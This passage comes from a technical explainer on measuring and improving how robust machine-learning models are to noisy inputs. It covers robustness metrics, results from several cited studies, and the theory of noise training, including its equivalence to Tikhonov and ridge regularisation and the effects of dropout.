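| Accuracy under noise | 57% | 80% | B |
| Corruption error | 86% | 40% | B |
| Performance drop | 3 points | 10 points | A |
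| Share of accuracy kept | 95% | 89% | A |
| Noisy error ÷ clean error | 1.08 | 2.00 | A |
| Relative corruption error | 15% | 50% | A |

Model B is right more often in both conditions, so anyone choosing between the two should take B. Yet four of the six measures favour A, including the share of accuracy kept, which Ben Braiek and Khomh call the robustness score. A five-point limit on the drop would also pass A and reject B. The drop is useful for judging how far a clean score overstates performance in use, but a test based on it needs a minimum accuracy as well. (Effective robustness, another measure, compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with what its clean accuracy would predict.)

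Real models can also keep a larger share of their clean score yet score lower under corruption. In *COD10K-C*, Sayem (2026) tested models that outline camouflaged animals, scoring the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1. Sayem's own model, RobustCODLite, keeps 92.3% of its clean score, falling from 0.685 to an average of 0.632 under corruption. SINet-v2 keeps 87.7%, but scores higher both without corruption (0.734) and with it (0.644). Under motion blur, however, RobustCODLite leads by 0.614 to 0.549, so someone with a shaky camera might prefer it. Sayem trained RobustCODLite on the same eight types of corruption that the benchmark contains and took the other models as published, so RobustCODLite's scores are weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar noise.

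A model's accuracy can also drop only slightly because the model makes little use of the noisy input. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, Saxena and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B answers 31.5% correctly with clean images and about 24% with no image. Corrupting the images raised its accuracy by about half a percentage point on average. The model ranked first of nine when this change was measured relative to how much each model gains from the images, but sixth by mCE.

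### Noisy error and robustness curves for regression

Regression has no share of right answers to compare. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use the noisy mean squared error instead:

MSE_ε = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + εᵢ))².

This number varies from run to run because the noise is random, so they look for a limit that it rarely exceeds. For a noise level σ and a significance level α, the model's θ-robustness is the smallest θ for which

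P(MSE_ε ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

Levene and Harris estimate θ by Monte Carlo sampling. They run many simulations, each of which adds fresh Gaussian noise to the test inputs and computes MSE_ε. With α = 0.05, MSE_ε is at most θ in 95% of the runs. A smaller θ means a more robust model. Levene and Harris also define a stability version of the error, which replaces the correct answer yᵢ with the clean prediction f(xᵢ).

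θ limits the average error over a whole test set, so it depends on the size of that set. Take the model y = 2x from the previous section, with noise of σ = 0.5, for which the expected squared error is 1.0. With 31 test examples θ is about 1.45, and with 1,000 it is about 1.07, because averages over more examples vary less. The model is equally robust in both cases. Nor does θ limit the error on any single input, which can be far larger.

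For classifiers, Levene and Harris replace the squared error with the Brier score. This is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, scaled so that a completely wrong prediction scores 1. In the earlier example, noise lowers the food app's probability for a real pizza from 0.95 to 0.55. If lasagne is the only other choice, the Brier score rises from 0.0025 to 0.2025. The app still answers "pizza", so the Brier score can reveal damage before any answer changes.

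A robustness curve plots θ, divided by the clean error, against σ. Levene and Harris computed this curve for five small networks. They raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, where σ = 1 means noise as large as the normal spread of each input. They fitted an S-shaped curve, the Gompertz function, to the results. The table shows their results when noise is added to every numeric input. The last column is an index from 0 to 1 that they use to compare the networks.

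| Data | Clean error | σ at which θ is twice the clean error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year (regression) | 10.19 | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates (regression) | 12.82 | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer (classification) | 0.020 | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease (classification) | 0.106 | above 1 | 0.28 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits (classification) | 0.014 | 0.153 | 0.17 |

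The two middle columns don't support a simple ranking. The digit classifier's error doubles early, but only from 0.014 to 0.028, which is still far below the heart-disease classifier's error of 0.106 on clean inputs. The regression results are only a proof of concept, as Levene and Harris acknowledge, because they tested each network on just 31 examples, the same ones it had learned from.

The index is harder to defend because it ignores how much the error rises. To compute it, Levene and Harris rescale every fitted curve so that its lower and upper limits are 0 and 1, which keeps only the noise levels at which the error rises. As a result, the cancer-deaths network ranks as the most robust, although its error doubles at a lower noise level than any other network's and, on the fitted curve, reaches about 94 times the clean error at σ = 1. The heart-disease network ranks fourth, although its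 error never doubles. To measure how much harm noise does, it is better to use the unscaled curves or to weight errors by the application's tolerance, as one might for a blood-oxygen sensor.

### Scaling noise in tables of data

The pixels in a photograph all have the same brightness scale, but the columns of a table have different units. Suppose a bank's customers have ages with a standard deviation of 10 years and credit limits with a standard deviation of $100,000. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 to both columns would change the ages substantially but barely change the credit limits. Levene and Harris therefore multiply σ by each column's standard deviation.

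Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) used the same scaling at the bank Wells Fargo, in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. They altered each row many times, took the root mean square of the changes in its prediction, and averaged the results over all rows. They tested three models that predict credit-card defaults in Taiwan: a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network.

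Tables often have correlated columns, such as this month's bill and last month's. Independent noise breaks the correlation and can produce combinations of values that no real customer could have, so Prakash R and colleagues also drew noise with the same correlations as the data. At 5% of each column's standard deviation, correlated noise changed the three models' predictions 12% to 17% more than independent noise did, because related columns moved in the same direction and their effects added up.

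Values in whole-number columns, such as a count of missed payments, need rounding after noise is added. If the column's standard deviation is 1, noise at 5% has a standard deviation of 0.05, and a value changes only if the noise exceeds 0.5, which is ten times the noise's standard deviation. In practice the noise is never that large, so the values would stay the same and the model would seem perfectly stable. Prakash R and colleagues enlarged the noise for such columns.

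Categorical inputs are also hard to add noise to because they have no natural small change. Changing "summer" to "winter" while leaving the temperature at 30 degrees creates an absurd input, and changing a customer's sex describes a different person. Levene and Harris add no noise to categorical inputs, which may partly explain the flat curve for heart disease, where 19 of the 28 inputs are categorical. Prakash R and colleagues also usually advise against changing categories, but offer a method for models that depend on them. It treats two categories as close if their average outcomes are similar, and allows only combinations that occur in the training data.

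When Prakash R and colleagues added noise only to the numeric columns, the boosted trees' predictions changed the most, but the neural network's changed the most when categories were altered too, because it relied more on them. The linear model was steadier than the boosted trees in most of these tests, but the boosted trees still ranked customers by risk most accurately on the altered data, and the researchers preferred them.

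### Noise that removes the correct answer

Strong noise can hide the object a model should recognise, and errors on such images show little about the model. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for adjusting image models, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often obscures the object. Testers can check whether objects are still recognisable by asking people to label a sample of the noisy images.

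In regression, even mild noise can change the true answer, as in the earlier aircraft example. The cancer-deaths network's only input is the calendar year, and σ = 1 corresponds to an error of about nine years, so even a perfect model's prediction error would rise. Prakash R and colleagues therefore recommend small disturbances, and warn that a model that barely responds to large ones may have learned too little.

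### Averages that hide failures

A small average loss over many corruptions can hide a large loss from one of them. When Saxena and colleagues tested Molmo2-8B on MMBench under 133 settings, it lost about two points on average but 33.9 in the worst setting. If a company's software resizes images in a way that resembles that setting, the average is a poor guide to how the model will perform. The study therefore also reports the worst drop and the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its accuracy.

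A system can also average internally, by combining many predictions into one answer. Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026), in *The Vote Hides the Failure*, studied this in systems that detect heart murmurs from sound recordings. Their data cover 942 patients, of whom 19.0% have a murmur, 73.8% have none and 7.2% are labelled "unknown". They rebuilt two systems from a 2022 competition, HMS-Net and a BiLSTM. Both divide recordings into short windows, classify each window, and combine the results into a label for the patient.

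They added three kinds of continuous noise (white, pink and uniform) at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 decibels down to 0, where the noise is as powerful as the heart sound. They also added salt-and-pepper noise, which put isolated spikes into 1% to 10% of the samples. At first they scaled the spikes to the full range of the signal, and accuracy collapsed even at 1%. They traced this to the size of the spikes rather than to fragile models, and reduced the spikes' size to three times the local standard deviation.

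The systems' own preprocessing caused another scaling problem. It raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 5 to 12 decibels for the BiLSTM and lowered it by 4 to 9 decibels for HMS-Net, so in a test at 10 decibels, the BiLSTM network would receive a signal at 15 to 22 decibels and the HMS-Net network one at 1 to 6. When both systems used a majority vote, the BiLSTM was more accurate in all 16 noise conditions, with an accuracy of 0.809 against 0.212 in the strongest white noise. This fairly compares the complete systems, but Ladislaus and colleagues accept that it can't show which network is more robust.

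Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a system that answered "no murmur" for every patient would score 0.738. The competition therefore used weighted accuracy, which counts a patient with a murmur five times, one whose murmur status is unknown three times, and one without a murmur once.

HMS-Net's original rule labels a patient as having a murmur if any recording seems to contain a murmur. On clean data, this rule's weighted accuracy was 2.9 points higher than that of a majority vote over the same predictions. With salt-and-pepper noise, the gap was 7.3 points when 1% of samples were affected, 16.8 at 5% and 13.4 at 10%. Ladislaus and colleagues conclude that the windows increasingly disagreed and that the original rule hid this disagreement.

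Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. If noise makes HMS-Net find murmurs everywhere, the original rule will label nearly every patient as having one. Given the patient numbers, a system that labelled every patient this way would have an accuracy of 0.19 but a weighted accuracy of 0.50. HMS-Net's accuracy under this rule did fall to 0.23 at the highest level of salt-and-pepper noise. Counts of each answer at each severity would settle the question, but Ladislaus and colleagues have not yet published them.

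They then tried noise training, in which they trained the already trained networks for 20 more epochs (passes through the training data) with continuous noise on every example. They kept salt-and-pepper noise for testing. One version used the full range of noise levels, and the other concentrated on the stronger white and uniform noise. They compared weighted accuracy before and after noise training in eight combinations of training version and test noise.

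In all eight, the BiLSTM's majority-vote score rose by 1.9 to 3.9 points, and its score under the original rule fell by 1.3 to 3.7 points. These figures are from the paper's table; the ranges in its text differ somewhat but have the same signs. Only two of the rises were statistically significant on their own. Ladislaus and colleagues point to the consistent signs as stronger evidence, but the eight results are not independent because they share patients and models. They also infer that the individual predictions did not improve, but this is uncertain because both scores are for whole patients and the data contain no correct labels for single windows. HMS-Net's scores mostly rose, but none of the changes in weighted accuracy was significant.

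The choice of metric mattered as much as the voting rule. With 1% salt-and-pepper noise, one version of the training lowered HMS-Net's accuracy by 8.3 points (highly significant) but its weighted accuracy by only 0.7 points (not significant). The network detected more of the murmurs, 83% instead of 74%, but correctly recognised fewer of the healthy patients, 63% instead of 77%. That trade-off might suit a clinic that screens for rare but serious disease, but it might not suit one with few specialists to see the extra referrals.

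## How does training on noisy inputs work?

When the noise is small, training on noisy inputs has nearly the same effect as adding a term to the loss that penalizes steep slopes, so the trained model is smoother and reacts less to noise when it is used. When the noise is large, the model learns a blurred version of the relation between inputs and answers.

### The algorithm

For a neural network, the procedure is:

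1. Draw a batch, which is a small random selection of training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ).
2. For each input in the batch, draw a fresh noise vector εᵢ, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and form xᵢ + εᵢ.
3. Keep the correct answer yᵢ.
4. Compute the average loss of the outputs f(xᵢ + εᵢ) against the answers yᵢ.
5. Adjust the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
6. Repeat with a new batch and new noise until the loss stops improving on examples held out of training.

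Developers then use the trained model as usual, without adding noise to the inputs it receives.

The developer has to choose the noise level, σ. Koistinen and Holmström (1991), in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, warn that its size "cannot be selected blindly". Their method leaves out each training example in turn, spreads noise around the others, and picks the σ that makes the left-out examples most likely.

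In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995), the standard analysis of the method, each example gets a different noise vector every time it is used in training. If training instead reused one noisy copy of the data, a flexible model could memorise the noise along with each example. With fresh noise, a model can fit all the noisy versions of an example only if its output is nearly constant around that example.

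Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, calculated what happens between these two extremes. They studied a two-layer network in which training adjusts only the second layer, and gave it a fixed number of noisy copies of each example. Such a network can fit every copy perfectly once it has as many adjustable weights as there are copies. For 1,000 examples, that takes 1,000 weights with one noisy copy of each and 10,000 with ten. The error on new examples peaks at this point, so adding copies moves the peak to larger networks. As the number of copies grows, the effect of the noise approaches that of a fixed penalty on the weights. The calculation rests on an unproved conjecture, but it matched their simulations closely.

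Drawing new noise each time an example is used makes little difference when a model can't memorise its training data. For example, a straight line with one slope, fitted to thousands of examples, comes out almost the same when it is fitted to a single noisy copy of the data.

Adding fresh noise to the answers instead of the inputs does not help with squared error. If the noise added to y has variance s², the expected loss is (f(x) − y)² + s², and s² is the same for every model. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, reached the same conclusion for weak noise. Ordinary label noise is more harmful because each wrong answer stays the same throughout training, so the model can fit it.

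Training with fresh noise takes longer because the program must present each example many more times to average over the noise, as Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) point out in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data*.

### Bishop's derivation

By 1995, experiments had shown that noise training could help networks on new examples. Bishop explained why by approximating the network near each training input with a Taylor expansion:

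f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f + ½ εᵀHε.

The gradient ∇f lists the slopes of f in each input direction, and H is the table of its second derivatives, which describe how f curves. Putting this into the squared error and keeping terms up to second order in ε gives

(f(x + ε) − y)² ≈ (f − y)² + 2(f − y) ε·∇f + (ε·∇f)² + (f − y) εᵀHε.

The next step is to average over the noise. The second term vanishes because ε has mean zero. The noise in different inputs is independent and has variance σ², so (ε·∇f)² averages to σ²|∇f|² and εᵀHε averages to σ²∇²f, where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives in each direction. The result is

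expected loss ≈ (f − y)² + σ²( |∇f|² + (f − y)∇²f ).

For example, take f(x) = x² at x = 1 with the label y = 0.5 and σ = 0.1. The loss without noise is 0.25. The slope and the second derivative are both 2, so the formula adds 0.01 × (4 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.05, for a total of 0.30. The exact expected loss is 0.3003.

The term σ²|∇f|² is never negative and grows with the steepness of the model, while σ²(f − y)∇²f can have either sign. Where the model's output is too high, the loss is lower if f is dome-shaped, because the average of f over the neighbourhood is then lower than its value at the centre. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, warn that the second term may encourage strong curvature if a model's predictions are too high or too low on average.

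Bishop argues that this term averages out near the best fit. Without noise, the function with the smallest squared error is the average answer for each input. If identical-looking plates of pasta contain anything from 400 to 600 calories, the best prediction is their average. With small noise, the best function differs from this average only by an amount proportional to σ². The errors f − y on individual plates may be large, but for each x they average to nearly zero, and the curvature term nearly vanishes with them. That leaves the loss

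average of (f − y)² + σ²|∇f|².

A penalty on the squared derivatives of a function is called Tikhonov regularisation, after the mathematician who developed it for problems with too little data to determine a unique answer. (Bishop's paper prints the curvature term with an extra factor of ½, and some later papers copy it. Rifai and colleagues give the coefficient used here.)

The correct answers in step 3 determine which slope the penalty favours. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe noise training as an assumption that slightly different inputs have approximately the same output. *Noise & pattern* (2025) drops that assumption in training a network to reproduce images in order to find defects. It adds the same noise to the input and the target image, so the error caused by the noise is Jε − ε, where J is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. The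 penalty becomes σ²‖J − I‖², which vanishes when the network passes small changes through unaltered. Ordinary noise training would instead penalise σ²‖J‖², which vanishes when the network ignores small changes.

### Linear regression

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the slope is w everywhere and the curvature is zero. The expansion has no further terms, so it is exact for noise of any size. Over n examples, the expected loss is

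Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + nσ²|w|².

This is ridge regression, a standard method for keeping weights small. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) gives the same result with both terms halved. Solving one equation therefore has the same effect as training on infinitely many noisy copies, without drawing any random numbers.

In the earlier example, y = 2x, the inputs have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. With a single weight b, ridge regression gives

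b = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + nσ²) = 2n / (n + 0.25n) = 1.6,

which is the attenuated slope found before.

The penalty applies to the weights but not to the constant term, because the constant has no input to add noise to. The penalty's strength also depends on the inputs' units. If the columns of a table have different noise levels σⱼ, the penalty is n Σ σⱼ²wⱼ², so a noise level that is large relative to one column's values and negligible relative to another's shrinks only the first column's weight.

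In a neural network, training on noisy inputs is no longer the same as penalising large weights. A weight penalty adds a multiple of the weights to each update, whatever the data. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) finds that input noise also changes the parts of the update that depend on the data. Noise with variance 0.25 restored one suppressed part and weakened another.

### Logistic regression

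Logistic regression is the simplest classifier that outputs a probability. It computes a score z = w·x, the log-odds of class 1, and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With labels y = 0 or 1 it can be written as

log(1 + eᶻ) − yz.

Noise changes the score from z to z + w·ε. The part containing the label, yz, is a straight line in z, so the noise averages out of it. The other part curves upwards, and its second derivative is p(1 − p). The variance of w·ε is σ²|w|², so the expected loss rises by about

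½σ² p(1 − p)|w|²

for each example. A linear regression model pays the same penalty for every example. Here the penalty depends on how sure the classifier is. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0475 at p = 0.95 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so an example on the boundary contributes about 25 times as much as one classified with 99% confidence.

The classifier can lower the penalty by using smaller weights, as in regression, or by moving the boundary away from the training examples so that fewer of them have a probability near one half. Wager and colleagues describe the penalty as encouraging both small weights and confident predictions. But if the boundary stays where it is, smaller weights make the predictions less confident. In the earlier example with classes centred at −1 and +1, noise training reduces the weight from 8 to 4 but leaves the threshold at 0.

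The formula is less accurate than its counterpart for regression. Wager and colleagues found that it overestimates the true penalty near p = 0.5 and underestimates it for very confident predictions. Suppose the noise changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation 2. At z = 0, the formula gives 0.50 and the true rise in the loss is about 0.37. At z = 5, where p is 99.3%, the formula gives 0.013 and the true rise is about 0.031. Large noise can push even a confident example across the decision boundary, and the curvature at the original score doesn't reflect this.

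The penalty does not depend on the labels, so a developer can also compute it on unlabelled examples. Wager and colleagues did this with film reviews, which are much easier to collect than to label.

### Large noise blurs the target

A Taylor expansion describes only small noise. For noise of any size, the best output under squared error is the average of the correct answers over all the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy reading. If the inputs are spread evenly over a range much wider than the noise, this is a weighted average of the target function around the reading, with the noise distribution as the weights. This operation, called convolution, also describes how a photograph blurs, and Reed and colleagues used it to describe noise training in 1992.

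Blurring a sine wave leaves its shape unchanged but reduces its height:

sin(kx) becomes e^(−k²σ²/2) sin(kx).

With noise of σ = 0.3, the best predictor of sin(3x) keeps 67% of the true amplitude, while the best predictor of sin(10x) keeps about 1%. Each wave of sin(10x) is 0.63 wide, so the noise mixes peaks with troughs and they cancel. Training on noisy inputs therefore removes fine detail first, whether that detail is an accident of the training data or a real feature of the task.

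Blurring alone leaves the slope of a straight line unchanged, because the values above and below each point balance. In the earlier example, the slope fell from 2 to 1.6 because inputs were more common near zero, so high readings were partly due to chance.

For a classifier, the target is the probability of a class, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a sharp boundary. Blurring makes the jump gradual but leaves the halfway point where it was, so a boundary between two broad regions stays in place. A narrow region, however, can disappear. Suppose a model has one input, and one class occupies an interval with another class on both sides. If the interval is shorter than about 1.35σ (0.4 at σ = 0.3), the blurred probability of the inner class is below one half everywhere, so the best classifier never predicts that class. Atypical inputs are at particular risk of this if they form small groups surrounded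 by a different class.

Real training sets have gaps between the examples. Koistinen and Holmström showed that, with a finite training set, the best function under noise is

f(x) = Σ K((x − xᵢ)/σ) yᵢ / Σ K((x − xᵢ)/σ),

where K is the noise distribution at standard scale. This is kernel regression, a weighted average of the training answers in which closer examples count more. If σ is much smaller than the gaps, the function copies the answer of the nearest example and jumps midway between neighbours. If σ is much larger than the whole range of the data, it returns nearly the same average everywhere. A useful noise level lies somewhere in between, and it gets smaller as the examples become denser. Holmström and Koistinen had earlier proved that noise training is consistent under certain technical conditions, meaning that it approaches the right function as the number of examples grows.

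A network only approximates this weighted average, and its own smoothness fills in some of the gaps. In Koistinen and Holmström's test with two classes and 44 training examples, the noise-trained network had an error rate of 18.9%, slightly lower than kernel regression's 20.1%. In their regression test, kernel regression was clearly better.

### An's objection

An derived the loss under noise more carefully and found that its penalty terms are "related to, but distinct from" those of regularisation. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, trace the difference to a term that depends on the errors f − y, and write that the earlier analyses had not noticed it. Bishop had noticed it. It is the curvature term, which he derived and then dropped. (He also found a mistake in the treatment of the second-order terms in a 1992 analysis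 by Matsuoka, who had described noise training as a penalty on sensitivity to the inputs.)

The sine waves show whether Bishop was right to drop the term. The table gives the best predictor's height as a fraction of the true height when the inputs are evenly spread.

| Loss minimised | sin(3x), σ = 0.1 | sin(3x), σ = 0.3 | sin(10x), σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact expected loss under noise | 95.6% | 66.7% | 1.1% |
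| Second-order formula with both terms | 95.5% | 59.5% | −350% |
| Slope penalty σ²\|∇f\|² alone | 91.7% | 55.2% | 10.0% |

At σ = 0.1, the formula with both terms is almost exact, but the slope penalty alone shrinks the wave about twice as much as noise does. An's objection is therefore correct even for small noise. Bishop showed that the curvature term is only of order σ⁴ at the best fit. A term that small can still shift the minimum, because changing f by order σ² near the best fit changes the rest of the loss by only about σ⁴.

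Halving the penalty would correct the error for these waves but would introduce one in linear regression, where the full penalty is exact. A developer who replaces noise with a slope penalty should therefore tune the penalty's strength separately instead of copying σ² from the formula.

Training with noise and penalizing the slope can give very similar results when each is tuned separately. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Rifai and colleagues measured error rates of 1.33% with noise, 1.31% with a slope penalty, and 1.82% with neither. Using both lowered the error to 1.19%. They point out that penalizing the slope at a training example flattens the function only very close to that example, whereas training with noise evaluates the function some distance away.

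The second-order formula can fail badly when the noise is large compared with the detail in the function, as the −350% in the table shows. As Bishop warned, the formula has no lower bound, although the true squared error can't be negative. The formula is therefore unsuitable as a training loss.

Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997) explain in *Noise Injection* when the approximation holds. A loss averaged over Gaussian noise follows the same equation as heat spreading through a solid, with σ² in the role of time. The second-order formula extrapolates from the averaged loss's rate of change at σ² = 0. This works well if the network is smooth everywhere, but if the network has sharp bends, the formula soon becomes inaccurate as σ² grows.

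In 1995 Bishop favoured direct penalties rather than training with noise. Another of his papers from that year, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, recommends regularisation for most practical applications. Noise is simpler to implement, since it requires only random numbers and no derivatives of the network with respect to its inputs.

### Noise along the data

So far the noise has been equally strong in every direction. For noise with a general covariance matrix C, the slope penalty becomes ∇fᵀC∇f, which penalises slopes most in the directions where the noise is strongest.

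Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, keep noisy inputs close to realistic ones. Real data often lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, most random changes to the pixels of a food photograph don't produce another food photograph. Ordinary Gaussian noise points almost entirely away from such a surface. Jacobsen and colleagues remove the part of the noise perpendicular to the surface, and show that training with the remaining noise penalises only steep changes in the model's output along the surface. Other versions of the method move the input along the curved surface itself. On strongly curved shapes, such as a rolled-up sheet, models trained with these methods generalised better than models trained with ordinary noise.

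Their aim was accuracy on new clean inputs. For robustness to a noisy sensor, noise that moves inputs off the surface is more relevant, because speckle turns a realistic photograph into an unrealistic one. Training only with noise along the surface does not penalize the model for steep slopes in the directions that speckle moves the input.

### Noise inside the network

A program can also add noise to the values that a network computes in its hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, added noise at the input and at every hidden layer. For regression, the main penalty with the squared error used above is

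Σₖ σₖ²‖Jₖ‖²,

where Jₖ holds the slopes of the output with respect to the values in layer k, and layer 0 is the input. For classification, factors like p(1 − p) weight the slopes, as in logistic regression.

Camuto and colleagues tested whether this penalty explains the effect of the noise by training some networks with noise and others with the penalty but no noise. The two groups had similar test losses throughout training. The penalty discourages functions that vary rapidly, as in the sine example, and it acts most strongly on the layers nearest the output. Noise from every earlier layer passes through the last layer, so the last layer's weights affect every term in the sum, whereas the first layer's weights affect only the term for input noise.

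A network can reduce the effect of noise added to a hidden layer by making the hidden values larger, but it can't enlarge its inputs to reduce the effect of input noise. For example, suppose a model computes a hidden value ax, adds noise with variance σ², and multiplies the result by b. With a = 1 and b = 2, the model computes 2x, and the noise adds 4σ² to the expected squared error. With a = 10 and b = 0.2, the model still computes 2x and is just as sensitive to its input, but the noise adds only 0.04σ². Multiplying the hidden values by random numbers instead prevents this, because the noise then grows with the values.

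Dropout, the best-known method of this kind, multiplies each value by zero with some probability q and by 1/(1 − q) otherwise, so that the average stays the same. Wager and colleagues analysed dropout applied to the inputs of logistic regression. The penalty is approximately

½ · q/(1 − q) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²wⱼ².

An input adds nothing to the penalty for examples where it is zero. A rare but informative input, such as an unusual word that identifies a document's topic, can therefore have a large weight. The word adds nothing to the penalty in documents that don't contain it, and little in documents where it makes the classifier confident. Wager and colleagues simulated 50 informative inputs that were each active 4% of the time, along with 1,000 uninformative ones. On examples with an active informative input, a classifier trained with dropout was right 73% of the time, compared with 66%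 for one trained with an ordinary penalty on the squared weights.

Newer theory suggests that this account may not apply to dropout in the hidden layers of very wide networks. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) studied networks whose output is the average of n hidden neurons. Dropping half of the neurons at random changes the output by about 1/√n of a typical neuron's value, which is 1% for 10,000 neurons. As n grows, the penalty remains only if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is of order 1/n, which they consider impractically small. At larger rates, dropout has the same effect as computing the updates without noise and then applying them to a random subset of the neurons.

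The result covers only two-layer networks with squared error. It also doesn't apply to input noise, because a noisy input reaches all the hidden neurons and the errors don't average out as the network gets wider.

In *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* (2022), Levi, Bloch and colleagues feed noise into the network through an extra node with its own trainable weights. Training can reduce the effect of the noise by shrinking those weights. Ordinary input noise passes through the same weights as the data, so training cannot make the network respond less to the noise without also making it respond less to the data.

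### Noise in text, and noise with rare large errors

Words, like other categorical inputs, have no natural small change, but a language model first converts each word or part of a word into an embedding, a list of numbers that can have noise added to it. *PRISM* (2026) adds this noise to make a model's answers more varied. It repeats the second-order expansion, in which the expected loss rises by half of σ² times the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the noisy embeddings. This is the general form of Bishop's result, before one chooses a particular loss.

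Impulse noise, which replaces some pixels with black or white, breaks one step of the derivation because the average change it makes to a pixel is generally not zero. If the noise replaces a pixel of brightness v with probability r, choosing black or white equally often, the average change is r(½ − v). Bright pixels become darker on average and dark ones brighter, so the first-order term no longer vanishes. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) keeps this term in its expansion and interprets it as a penalty on sensitivity to the input. Its argument uses an upper bound that grows with the slope of the loss, but the term itself can be negative, so the bound alone doesn't prove that training reduces the slope.

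Yuan and colleagues studied alpha-stable noise, a family that includes Gaussian noise but also allows rare, very large errors, like bursts of noise on a telephone line. The family has a parameter α between 0 and 2. The noise is Gaussian at α = 2, and smaller values make extreme errors more common. Below α = 2 the variance is infinite, so Bishop's formula, which requires a finite σ², doesn't apply.

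The blurring view still applies. When inputs are evenly spread, Yuan and colleagues' definition of the noise implies that sin(kx) is multiplied by e^(−γk^α), where γ sets the size of the noise. Cauchy noise (α = 1) with γ = 0.135 reduces sin(3x) to 67% of its height, just as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 does, but it leaves 26% of sin(10x) instead of 1%. More fine detail survives because most of the errors are small enough to preserve it, and the rare large ones affect coarse and fine detail alike.

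Yuan and colleagues trained classifiers on images of digits and objects, heartbeat recordings and hand movements. They made ten noisy copies of each training set and kept the clean one. Training with Gaussian noise gave some protection against noise with large errors, but training with noise with α = 0.9 or 1 gave more, and did at least as well on clean inputs and on inputs with Gaussian noise. The advantage was smaller for images, possibly because they clipped the noisy pixels to the valid brightness range, which removes the most extreme errors.

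Two of the four training sets had 100 examples or fewer, and the main digit classifier had only three units in each layer. Yuan and colleagues also report results for each kind of noise at its best γ, so a developer who has to choose γ in advance may gain less.

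## How much does noise training help classifiers, and what does it cost?

If developers know what noise a classifier will encounter, they can add it to some of the training images and recover almost all the accuracy the classifier would otherwise lose. This often lowers accuracy on clean images by one or two percentage points, and sometimes by much more. Both effects depend on how strong the noise is, how many images receive it, and what else the training includes.

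### The share of noisy images

Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, tested how many noisy images are enough. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as birds and trucks. Their network was ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They tried three corruptions at three strengths each:

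- Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5
- salt-and-pepper noise that turned 5%, 10% or 20% of the pixels black or white
- Gaussian blur with a width of 0.5, 1 or 2 pixels

For each of the nine combinations, they corrupted between 0% and 100% of the 45,000 training images, in nine steps, and repeated every training run ten times. They tested the networks on 10,000 clean images and again on the same images after corrupting all of them in the same way as in training.

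The benefit of noise training was clearest for the strongest salt-and-pepper noise. Networks trained only on clean images classified about 25% of the noisy test images correctly. When 10 to 20% of the training images were noisy, accuracy rose to about 91%. Most of the improvement came from the first 5% of noisy images, and accuracy changed little beyond about 10%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 91% and 92%, even when a larger share of the training images was noisy.

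Training on blurred images reduced clean accuracy more. With the strongest blur, blurring 10 to 20% of the training images raised accuracy on blurred test images from about 20% to above 80%. But as the share of blurred images approached 100%, clean accuracy dropped by around 20% for the two stronger blurs. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 left clean accuracy fairly stable, while σ = 0.3 and 0.5 lowered it as the share of noisy images grew.

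The difference probably comes from what each corruption destroys. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves at least 80% of the pixels intact, so a network can work out the damaged ones from their neighbours. A blur two pixels wide removes most of the fine detail from a 32-pixel image, and a network trained only on blurred images never learns to use that detail.

These are best-case figures, because the test noise had the same type and strength as the training noise. A developer who trains with the wrong type or strength of noise may gain much less.

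### Alternating clean and noisy epochs

A developer can also vary the noise during training. In July 2026, *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* proposed repeating a cycle of P epochs on clean images followed by L epochs on noisy ones. The main experiments used P = 5 and L = 1, and added either Gaussian or impulse noise to every image in the noisy epochs.

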